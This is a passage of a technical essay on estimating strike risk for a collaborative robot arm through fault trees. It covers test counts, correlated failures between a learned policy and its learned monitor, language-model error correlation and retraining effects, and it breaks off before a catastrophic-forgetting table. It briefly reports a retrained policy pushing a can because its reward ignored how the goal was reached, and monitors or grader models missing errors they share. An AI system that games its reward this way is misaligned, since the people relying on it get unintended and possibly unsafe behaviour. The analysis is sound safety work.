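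Testing the monitor on the policy's own errors would help, because M matters only when the policy errs. Collecting 60 errors, one for each trial, would take about 6,000 encounters at a rate of one error per hundred. Testers could stage dangerous movements instead, but those might be easier for the monitor to detect than the ones the policy really makes.

### How much testing robots get

Evaluations of robot policies are usually far smaller than this. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, give 20 to 40 as the typical number of real trials. A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) shows that even with ten successes in ten trials, the 95 percent interval for the success rate extends down to 72 percent. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, the margin of error for a policy that succeeds about half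 the time is roughly 30 percentage points with 10 trials and 10 points with 100.

*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30 real attempts per task. The new policy assembled a gear in 25 of them, which gives an interval of 66.4 to 92.7 percent for its success rate. The best of the three older methods succeeded in 11, with an interval of 21.9 to 54.5 percent. Thirty attempts were enough to show which policy is better at this task, but the better policy's failure rate could still be anywhere from about one in fourteen to one in three, which is too wide a range for a fault tree.

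Much recent statistical work in robotics also compares policies. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used blind, randomized trials to compare policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) lets testers stop as soon as the evidence favours one policy, which took up to 70 percent fewer trials than a fixed-length test. Stopping early does not show that the favoured policy fails in fewer than 1 percent of encounters.

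The number of trials can also overstate the evidence. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that trials may be correlated if they share a setup or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real trials for reporting a single success rate, but for a claim about unfamiliar objects it counts objects, not trials. By the same reasoning, 300 encounters with one worker in one pair of gloves would provide little evidence of how the arm behaves around other workers.

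In *HandsOn* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot hands, for example, the 95 percent interval for one policy's success rate is 28.0 to 30.1 percent if only the episodes vary, and 22.8 to 36.0 percent if the tasks vary too. The narrow interval covers only the tasks in the benchmark, so predicting how the policy would do on other tasks of the same kind requires the wide one.

### Separate estimates for separate situations

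A single average can hide a situation in which the policy performs badly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating conditions into situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day, and estimate performance in each. They tested a neural network that detects people in images taken from cars:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
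|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

Each estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed counts, so the last row is (5 + 1) / (22 + 2). This keeps tiny samples from producing extreme estimates. For example, the data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. CUBICS estimates the detection rate for trucks on foggy nights as one third instead of zero and marks the estimate as highly uncertain.

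Herd and colleagues calculate an overall rate by weighting each situation by its frequency. The result is again 0.653, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty on their scale, and they consider the simple pooled estimate overconfident. Whether it is overconfident depends on what the estimate is for. If the test images are a random sample of what the car will meet, pooling them is a sound way to estimate the average. The separate estimates are needed when the mix of situations changes. For example, if 10 percent of the people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, the overall rate would fall to about 0.61.

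Splitting the data by situation leaves less data for each one, and three conditions with two values each already make eight situations. The 22 cases in fog may also contain less information than 22 independent ones, since people in the same image share the same fog. If software sorts images into the wrong situations, easy cases end up among the hard ones. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-weather cases into the fog group, the estimate for fog rose visibly.

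Suppose the supplier's estimate of P for the arm comes from 1,000 encounters. There were 6 errors in the 200 encounters where workers reached across and 4 in the other 800. The 95 percent intervals for the error rate are 1.4 to 6.4 percent when workers reach across and 0.2 to 1.3 percent when they don't. An installer whose workers often reach across should spend most of any further testing on that situation.

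### Rare failures and simulated trials

Testers can also seek out difficult situations and correct for this afterwards. In this method, called **importance sampling**, they weight each trial by how often its situation occurs in use, divided by how often it occurs in the test.

When stemmed glasses are 1 percent of the load, the invented dishwasher robot breaks about 0.11 percent of the items it handles, so a test with 1,000 items from an ordinary load would produce about one breakage. If half of the 1,000 items are stemmed glasses, testers can expect about 50 broken glasses, because the robot breaks one in ten. Each broken glass gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the extra glasses, so together they contribute 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1 percentage points to the estimated breakage rate. This test needs only about a fifth as many items as the ordinary one to reach the same precision.

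This method is weakest on cases the testers did not think were difficult. An ordinary plate has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, so a single broken one would nearly triple the estimate. If no ordinary plate breaks during the test, the estimate comes out slightly too low, and the testers can't tell.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) used a small network to predict which scenarios are risky and tested more of those. For a simulated four-legged robot on bumpy ground, they estimated 3.58 failures per 10,000 runs from about 120,000 weighted runs. Ordinary testing would produce about one failure every 2,800 runs. From 50 trials of a real arm putting a banana on a plate, they estimated a failure rate of 11.15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 6.22 to 16.72 percent.

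Fifty ordinary trials with a similar result would give an interval of roughly 5 to 23 percent, so the weighting seems to have helped. But the weights were very unequal, and He and colleagues calculate an effective sample size of only 12.44, so their interval may be too narrow. The estimate also applies only to the set of scenarios they drew the trials from, which may differ from what the robot meets in use.

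Other methods shift the sampling towards failures as the test proceeds. In the numerical examples of *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), one such method is accurate for probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds an error guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. However, even a precise estimate from a simulator applies only to the simulator, and it leaves out failures caused by anything the simulator doesn't model, such as glossy gloves.

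Badithela and colleagues use real trials to correct for this. They repeat each real trial in simulation, with a model of the same object in the same place, and then run many more simulations. Their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score),

where the second average covers only the paired trials. In their tests, a robot arm had to pick up toy kitchen items and put them down somewhere else, with 60 paired trials per estimate. For a policy whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulations saved about a quarter of the real trials. With a correlation of 0.59, the saving was about a fifth. In another set-up the correlation was close to zero, and simulation saved nothing.

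Saving a quarter would help with the 300 trials of the arm's policy. Testing the top event directly would still be impractical, because it would take 1.4 million encounters even with that saving.

### Carrying the uncertainty through the tree

The basic events now have probability intervals instead of single values. In a coherent tree, making any basic event more likely never makes the top event less likely. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* that two calculations are therefore enough to find the top event's interval, one with every basic event at the lower end of its interval and one with every basic event at the upper end. Any program that evaluates ordinary fault trees can do both.

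Suppose testers have observed each of the arm's failures ten times:

| Basic event | Failures / trials | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 / 1,000 | 0.0054 to 0.0183 |
| M | 10 / 200 | 0.027 to 0.090 |
| C | 10 / 10,000 | 0.00054 to 0.00184 |
| S | 10 / 10,000 | 0.00054 to 0.00184 |
| B | 10 / 1,000,000 | 0.0000054 to 0.0000184 |

The risk of a strike is 0.41 in a million with the lower end of every range and 6.8 in a million, about 17 times as high, with the upper end of every range.

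A **fuzzy number** replaces the single interval with nested intervals, one for each level of plausibility. An expert might consider 0.01 the most plausible value for P, anything from 0.007 to 0.014 quite plausible, and anything outside 0.004 to 0.02 impossible. The program then does two calculations for each level. Dang and colleagues used ten levels on 125 randomly generated trees, and nearly every calculation took less than three seconds. Fuzzy numbers are useful when expert opinion is the only evidence, but a degree of plausibility is not a probability, so the result can't be read as a 95 percent confidence interval for the true risk.

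All five probabilities are unlikely to be at their upper ends at once, so Sherry, Shortle and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Integrating System Safety Models into SysML*, use random draws. After k failures in n trials, they model the unknown failure probability with a gamma distribution with shape k + 0.5 and rate n, whose average is (k + 0.5)/n. A computer draws one value for each basic event, evaluates the tree, and repeats this many times. For the arm, about 95 percent of the results would lie between 0.8 and 3.5 in a million.

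Sherry and colleagues also work backwards from a limit on the top event's probability. In one example, the output of an AND gate with three inputs may have a probability of at most 0.01. Two of the inputs are known to lie between 0.3 and 0.4 and between 0.1 and 0.2. Dividing 0.01 by the product of their lower bounds gives 0.333, the largest value of the third input that could be acceptable. A designer who wants to be sure of meeting the limit has to divide by the product of the upper bounds, which gives 0.125.

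If the installer's limit for the arm is 2 strikes per million encounters, and the other four probabilities are as in the original tree, P may be as high as 0.0165. But if the probabilities of glare and scanner failures are at the upper ends of their ranges, those two alone cause 3.4 strikes per million encounters. In that case a better policy could not bring the risk below the limit, so the installer would do better to spend money on measuring S and C than on improving the policy.

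### When two estimates share the same data

Drawing a separate value for each basic event assumes that the errors in the estimates are unrelated. Suppose the installer adds a second scanner of the same model, so that both must fail before a person can come too close unnoticed. The only evidence is one failure in 1,000 tests of that model. With separate draws, the average probability that both fail is 0.0015 × 0.0015, or 2.25 in a million. But both scanners have the same failure rate, so the computer should draw one value and use it twice, which raises the average to 3.75 in a million.

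The difference is largest when data are scarce. If the 1,000 tests had produced no failures, using one draw for both scanners would triple the average. With ten failures, it would add only about 10 percent. The increase occurs even if one scanner's failure has no effect on the other's, because both scanners share the error in the estimate.

The policy and the monitor have different failure rates, but a single draw can't fix their estimates if both come from the same unrepresentative tests. Suppose hardly anyone at the test site wore dark gloves, which confuse both networks, and the true values of P and M at this bench are twice the estimates. The policy, monitor and scanner would then fail together four times as often as calculated, and the total risk would be 3.2 in a million instead of 1.61.

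Using the upper ends of both intervals, 0.0183 and 0.090, would still underestimate the true values, which would be 0.02 and 0.10 in this case. The intervals allow for chance in the 1,000 encounters but not for testing with the wrong gloves. More encounters at the same site would narrow the intervals without correcting this error, so the installer needs tests with the gloves that people wear at this bench.

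## Checking whether the basic events fail independently

For the invented arm, the figure of 0.5 strikes per million encounters from cut set {P, M, S} is correct only if the monitor catches the policy's errors as reliably as it catches other dangerous movements. Testing the two networks separately can't show whether it does.

### How failures come to coincide

In the simplest case, one event disables two components at once, as glare (C) does to the arm's policy and monitor. Once the analyst adds this event to the fault tree, it no longer makes the remaining events dependent.

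Failures can also coincide because the same situations are difficult for both components. If the worker's glove is almost the colour of the bench, the policy is more likely to steer the robot into the hand, and the monitor is more likely to fail to detect it. Neither component has broken, neither error causes the other, and both networks still work correctly in many such encounters.

In other cases, one failure causes another. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) analyses a car in which one network detects obstacles and another checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. Both run on the same processor, so a slow calculation in one can make the other miss its deadline.

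Suppose the arm's two networks also share a processor. In one of every ten policy errors, the policy's program runs too long, so the arm keeps following an outdated command and the monitor gets no processor time. The probability that both fail rises from 0.0005 to 0.00145, and the risk of a strike rises from 1.61 to about 2.6 in a million. An analyst can take these overruns out of P and draw them as a separate event that feeds both branches. Giving the monitor its own processor would remove the problem.

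For longer chains, Stamatelatos and colleagues define each event after the first as conditional on the earlier ones. In their example, a pump leaks rocket fuel, the leak is big enough to explode (given that there is a leak), and the fuel meets an ignition source (given a leak of that size). The analyst can then multiply the probabilities, as in the general rule for an AND gate.

### The beta factor

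Hardware engineers also allow for shared causes that the fault tree doesn't show. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention valves installed backwards and never tested afterwards, undetected flaws in a material, and vibration that reaches several parts. The **beta-factor model** makes this allowance with β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the redundant components. Their example has three parts that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the parts fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion demands. If β is 1 percent, they fail together once in 100,000 demands, which is 10,000 times as often.

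For an arm with two scanners of the same model and a β of 5 percent, the probability that both scanners fail has two parts:

- a common cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- two separate failures: 0.00095 × 0.00095 = 0.0000009

The tree represents this with an OR gate whose inputs are the common cause and an AND gate over the two separate failures. The probability that both scanners fail is then about 0.000051, roughly 50 times the 0.000001 that independence would give. The risk of a strike becomes 0.19 in a million, compared with 0.11 for independent scanners and 1.61 for a single scanner. The second scanner still reduces the risk greatly, but more scanners of the same model would reduce it almost no further.

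Engineers estimate β from records of past failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend such an allowance wherever a design relies on identical active components, but the policy and the monitor are not identical, and a newly installed pair has no failure records. If an analyst applied the scanners' 5 percent to the policy's errors, the calculated risk with one scanner would be 2.1 in a million, but no evidence would support that figure.

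### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A second copy of a program does not protect against faults in the program, because both copies fail on the same inputs. In the 1970s, researchers proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same task and combining their outputs by vote, a method called N-version programming. Reliability calculations for these systems assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

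The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote 18, all from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

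Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed only 71 times, but the same two Irvine programs also failed each time, so a vote among the three could not have given the right answer in any of those cases.

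About half of the faults involved more than one program. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. Several programmers forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

However, two programs with the same mistake do not always fail in the same cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer after rounding. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one of them failed in only eight cases. A fault tree's result depends on how often components fail together, which may differ from how many faults they share.

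Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs. The programs they tested had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming also attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, in the experiment, groups of three programs with majority voting were still on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

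### Why separate teams are not enough

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how programs can fail together even if the teams have no influence on each other. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. Two programs from separate teams then both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

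The first term on the right is what an analyst gets by multiplying the two failure rates. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. If they are not, one program's failure is evidence that the input was difficult, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with five possible inputs:

| Share of inputs | One program fails | Both programs fail |
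|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

Multiplying 0.0058 by itself gives 0.000034, less than a hundredth of the correct figure. The second program reduces the probability of failure by only about a third, because almost all the risk comes from inputs that are difficult for most teams.

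Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989 that the teams don't have to work in the same way. A project manager can require different programming languages or different test methods, for example. Inputs then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance measures whether the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are difficult for one method are easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance in one experiment, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

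If two methods produce equally reliable programs, two programs built with different methods should on average fail together less often than two built with the same method. This applies to systems that are safe as long as either program works. With majority voting among three programs, using different methods can make the system less reliable. The benefit can also disappear if the second method produces much less reliable programs.

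Testing can also change the dependence between failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each program more reliable while making the programs less diverse. The same could happen to a policy and a monitor if developers add the same difficult images to the training data of both. The remaining errors would then be in situations that neither network has learned to handle.

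### Coinciding errors among learned models

N-version programming was expensive because each additional program cost about as much as the first. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are experimenting with multiple versions again. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the programs they write may share those mistakes.

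In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

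These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, and an analyst also needs to know how often that happens. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in one measure. It is the share of answer pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, among pairs where at least one answer is wrong. For the arm, what matters is whether the monitor misses the policy's error, even if the two networks make different mistakes.

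*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent. If 15 models were each right only half the time and erred independently, all of them would be wrong on 0.003 percent. A majority vote among the 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

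Tasks with numerical answers give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probabilities of events in 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have expected makes every good forecaster wrong in the same direction.

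*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. On one set of questions, combining the 15 models did not reduce their average bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' data, models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so buying a model from a different supplier may not reduce the correlation much.

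In an experiment that resembles a monitor watching a policy, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade those of other models. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. Similarly, a monitor that compares the policy's movement with the movement it would have chosen could approve a dangerous movement if it would have made the same choice.

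### Policies and their monitors

There is less evidence on robots. The studies of language models count wrong answers to written questions, and those counts can't be converted into the probability that a monitor fails to detect a hand. The studies still give a reason for caution, particularly about vision-language-action models, which developers usually build from networks trained on web data. If the policy and the monitor start from the same network, or from networks trained on much the same images, they may fail on the same inputs.

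Yuhas and Easwaran avoid this problem in their fault tree by making an assumption. They account for the delays that the two networks cause each other on the shared processor, but assume that the networks' results are independent when neither misses its deadline, because developers train the monitor separately. Separately trained networks can still fail on the same inputs, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

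Some monitors depend on the policy more directly. Yuhas and Easwaran point out that a monitor that takes its input from another network's inner layers is tightly coupled to that network. If the policy's first layers fail to distinguish the hand from a dark bench, such a monitor has no other image to detect it from.

Dependence could also reduce the risk. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images should respond most often when the policy is least reliable. It might then catch more of the policy's errors than expected from its average detection rate, which would be a case of Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance. An installer can't tell which effect is stronger without testing the two networks together.

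Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) that in aviation a backup may meet a less demanding development standard than the main function if the two are sufficiently independent. When the main function is learned, they suggest that the backup meet the stricter standard instead.

### What shared difficulty does to the arm

Suppose the worker's hand is hard to see in 5 percent of encounters, for example because of a dark glove. Testers record how often the policy errs, and they stage dangerous movements to measure how often the monitor misses them.

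| | Ordinary encounters (95%) | Unusual encounters (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: the policy errs | 0.002 | 0.162 | 0.01 |
| M: the monitor misses a dangerous movement | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.00004 | 0.10044 | 0.00506 |
| Strikes per million encounters | 1.07 | 103 | 6.2 |

P and M have the same averages as in the original tree, and within each column the two are independent. Yet they occur together in 0.506 percent of encounters, ten times the product of their averages. Littlewood and Miller's formula adds a covariance of 0.00456 to that product, which is 0.0005. The risk of a strike rises from 1.61 to about 6.2 in a million, and 84 percent of it comes from the unusual encounters.

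The monitor misses 5 percent of the staged movements but 51 percent of the policy's own errors, because 81 percent of those errors happen in unusual encounters, where the monitor performs worst.

Developers could easily improve the averages without making the arm much safer. If further training removed every error the two networks make in ordinary encounters, P would fall to 0.0081 and M to 0.031. An analyst who multiplied the new averages would calculate a risk of 1.3 in a million, but the true risk would be 6.1 in a million, almost the same as before.

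### Four remedies, in order of preference

The best remedy is to draw the shared cause as a basic event. This gives the right answer if the cause almost always produces both failures, as glare is assumed to do in the tree, and it also helps the analyst identify what to fix. It is less accurate for causes that only make failures more likely. If the analyst drew "unusual encounter" as an event that always disables both networks, the calculated risk would be about 52 in a million, eight times too high.

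For shared difficulties, it is better to split the encounters by condition, calculate the tree for each condition, and take a weighted average of the results, as in the table. If the share of unusual encounters doubled, the analyst would only have to change the weights to 90 and 10 percent, which gives a risk of 11.3 in a million. If many conditions overlap, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of conditional probabilities, can represent them.

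A split can still leave some dependence within each group. Suppose half of the unusual encounters involve black gloves, with P at 0.30 and M at 0.95, and the other half have P at 0.024 and M at 0.29. The averages for unusual encounters are still 0.162 and 0.62, but the risk is now 8.4 in a million. Littlewood and colleagues therefore hold that a developer may not claim a lower probability of joint failure than such a split gives. They expect the true probability to be at least that high, since situations of the same kind usually pose similar problems to both designs.

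Measuring joint failures directly avoids this problem, because the count includes those that nobody can explain. Testers run the policy with a dummy hand for 6,000 encounters, which produces about 60 policy errors, and count how many the monitor misses. A monitor that failed independently of the policy would miss about three, while the one in the example would miss about 30. If it misses 30 of 60, the 95 percent interval for its miss rate on these errors is 37 to 63 percent. With P at 0.01, the risk of a strike is then between 4.8 and 7.4 in a million.

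However, the measurement holds only for the mix of encounters in the test, unless the testers recorded the conditions and counted joint failures separately under each condition. Doing so combines the second and third remedies and is usually worth the extra record-keeping.

Direct measurement also becomes impractical when joint failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. They also find the informal arguments for it too weak. For the arm, testers can measure how often P and M occur together, but measuring how often S occurs with both would take too long.

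An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can still put bounds on the risk of a strike. The probability that two events both happen is at most the smaller of their probabilities, and it can be as low as zero unless the two add up to more than 1. For P and M, the range is 0 to 0.01, so the risk of a strike is between 1.1 in a million, if the monitor catches every policy error, and 11.1 in a million, if it catches none.

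An installer who can accept 11.1 strikes per million encounters needs no further information about the two networks. If the limit is 2 per million, the bounds don't show whether the system meets it. The bounds also depend on the assumption that the scanner and the brake fail independently of everything else. Without that assumption, the upper bound is 1,010 per million, the probability that the scanner or the brake fails. Evidence that nothing in the scanner depends on the camera, the networks or their power supply would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of M.

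### Multiplying the failure rates of a car's sensors

The same issue arises on a much larger scale in automated driving. Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, divides a car's perception into two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. According to Mobileye, this makes the channels more independent, in the sense that the probability that both miss a critical object is the product of each channel's probability of missing it.

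This would greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the data needed to validate each channel at tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that combines all the sensor data from the start. A 2018 article by Timothy B. Lee of Ars Technica, reproduced by MacSurfer, explains the calculation. If each channel makes a serious error less than once in 30,000 hours, both should do so at the same time no more than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion.

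Separate camera and radar channels make sense because low sun can blind a camera but doesn't affect radar, and the two channels use different software. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares them to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone (*The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, reprinted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance). He expects the probability that both crash at once to be the product of their separate probabilities. That is correct only if the failures are independent, and a shared cause can make both fail, as when two phones in the same pocket get wet.

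Lee questions whether the channels fail independently and reports similar doubts from Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles. Mobileye argues that approximate independence is enough. The calculation does leave some margin for error, because it counts two errors as simultaneous if they occur within the same hour. Independent errors that last only a second would overlap less than a thousandth as often as they would fall within the same hour.

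A shared cause removes this slack by making both channels err at the same moment. If just 1 percent of the camera channel's errors come from situations that also cause the radar and lidar channel to err, both fail about once in 3 million hours, which is 300 times the rate given by the product. Heavy spray might be such a situation, as might a type of object that was rare in both channels' training data. Littlewood and colleagues point out that using different sensors reduces the correlation between physical failures but does not ensure that failures in the software that processes the data are independent.

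The saving in test hours also disappears if Mobileye has to demonstrate independence by testing. For both channels to fail together no more than once in 900 million hours, at most one camera error in 30,000 may coincide with an error in the other channel. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 90,000 camera errors without a coincidence. At one error per 30,000 hours, that is 2.7 billion hours of driving. Allowing ten times as many coincidences would reduce this to 270 million hours, still in the range that using separate channels was supposed to avoid.

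Tens of thousands of hours per channel can therefore support a claim about each channel but not about the two together. Mobileye wrote in 2024 that a long average time between failures is critical but not sufficient to demonstrate safety, although its concern was reckless driving rather than dependence between sensors. Testers could learn more about dependence by collecting situations in which the cameras fail and running the radar and lidar channel on them. If that channel also failed in 1 percent of such situations, a few hundred would be enough to detect it, but they would not be enough to rule out a rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, both channels would still fail together once in 30 million hours.

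## Revising the tree after the policy is retrained

Developers retrain a policy to correct its errors, teach it new tasks or make it faster. The new version has different weights, so counts of the old version's failures no longer show how often the policy fails. Sometimes the analyst only has to enter a new failure estimate in the fault tree, but sometimes the tree's structure is wrong and has to be revised.

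### Three kinds of change

Retraining can change how often a failure already in the tree occurs. Suppose it halves P, the probability that the invented arm's policy moves it into occupied space, from 0.01 to 0.005. If nothing else has changed, the analyst updates P, and the calculated risk falls from 1.61 to 1.31 strikes per million encounters. The drop is small because glare still causes most of the risk.

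Retraining can also change how often the policy fails at the same time as other parts. Suppose the monitor learned from recordings of the old policy, which tended to drift slowly towards the hand. The new policy errs half as often, but many of its errors are sudden, and the monitor misses 40 percent of them. Cut set {P, M, S} then has probability 0.005 × 0.4 × 0.001, or 2 in a million, and the total risk is about 3.1 in a million, nearly twice what it was before. Testing each part separately would not reveal this, so the analyst has to measure joint failures again.

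A retrained policy can fail in a way that the tree does not include. If this failure can lead to a strike, the analyst has to redraw the tree, because it is missing a minimal cut set.

### An arm that is too fast to stop

Suppose the developers retrained the arm with a reward for finishing sooner. The policy's ordinary errors become half as frequent, but in one encounter in 10,000 the arm now heads for the hand too fast for any stop to work. Before it comes to rest, a braking arm travels

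v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brake engages and a the deceleration. With a delay of a tenth of a second and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second stops within 3.75 centimetres. At 75 centimetres a second it needs 18.75. If the stop signal comes when the hand is 10 centimetres away, the faster arm is still moving at 66 centimetres a second when it reaches the hand.

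The scanner and the brake both work in such an encounter, so neither S nor B has occurred. The analyst needs a new event, F, for movements into occupied space that are too fast to stop, and counts these under F only, not under P. Since F causes a strike without any other failure, it goes directly under a new OR gate at the top:

top = F ∨ ((P ∨ C) ∧ (((M ∨ C) ∧ S) ∨ B)).

| Minimal cut set | Before retraining, per million encounters | After, with only P updated | After, with F added |
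|---|---|---|---|
| {P, M, S} | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| {C, S} | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| {P, B} | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| {C, B} | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| {F} | | | 100 |
| Sum | 1.61 | 1.31 | 101.31 |

The risk is now about 1 in 10,000, roughly sixty times the first estimate. A bench expected to have one strike in 25 years would now have about five every two years. An analyst who updated only P would have reported that retraining made the arm 19 percent safer.

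The ranking of the events changes too. The scanner's share of the risk falls from 93 percent to about 1 percent, so adding a second scanner would have removed most of the original risk but would now remove almost none.

A test of 500 encounters, far more than most robot policies get, would miss F 95 percent of the time, because 0.9999^500 is about 0.95. For a 95 percent chance of seeing F at least once, testers need about 30,000 encounters, which would take more than a year at one bench. If they see no failures in 30,000, the bound for tests without failures shows only that F's rate is at most 1 in 10,000, which still allows sixty times the original risk. Testing the parts separately doesn't reduce the number of encounters needed, because F doesn't have to coincide with a second failure. Testers therefore need a way to find such failures other than waiting for strikes.

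### New behaviour from retraining

Retraining can change how long a policy takes to complete a task. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports that episodes gradually get shorter when reinforcement learning succeeds. The policy may be taking more direct paths rather than moving faster, but a more direct path can pass through the place where a worker rests a hand. Other methods shorten episodes on purpose. *PolicyTrim* (2026) adds a reward for saving steps, while *SpeedTuning* (2026) keeps the original policy and trains a second one to set how fast the first one runs, so an installer who compared only the original policy's weights before and after would find no difference.

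*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) describes a less predictable change. In one simulated task, a two-armed robot must put a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, moved it and set it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. The reward depended only on where the can ended up, so pushing scored as well as grasping. Success rose from 28.1 to 61.2 percent. A fault tree drawn for grasping would include events such as dropping the can, but probably not trapping a person's hand between the can and the pot.

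Training on more demonstrations can also introduce failures. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that had trouble grasping objects on a new robot. Training it on demonstrations of picking things up mostly restored its ability to grasp, but it then picked up a green cube when told to take the purple one. A count of failed grasps would show only the improvement. If the invented arm took spoken instructions, a worker might say "wait" before reaching in, and the tree would need an event for the retrained arm no longer responding to the word.

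### What a retrained policy forgets

A network that learns something new can lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how serious this problem is for vision-language-action models.

Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, started with a model called π0-FAST and ten simulated household tasks. Another program flagged moments when the policy was likely to need help, and an expert then demonstrated how to finish the task from there. Karli and Fitzgerald collected such recordings for the five tasks with low success and retrained the policy on different mixtures of old and new data. They ran each version 500 times, 50 times per task:

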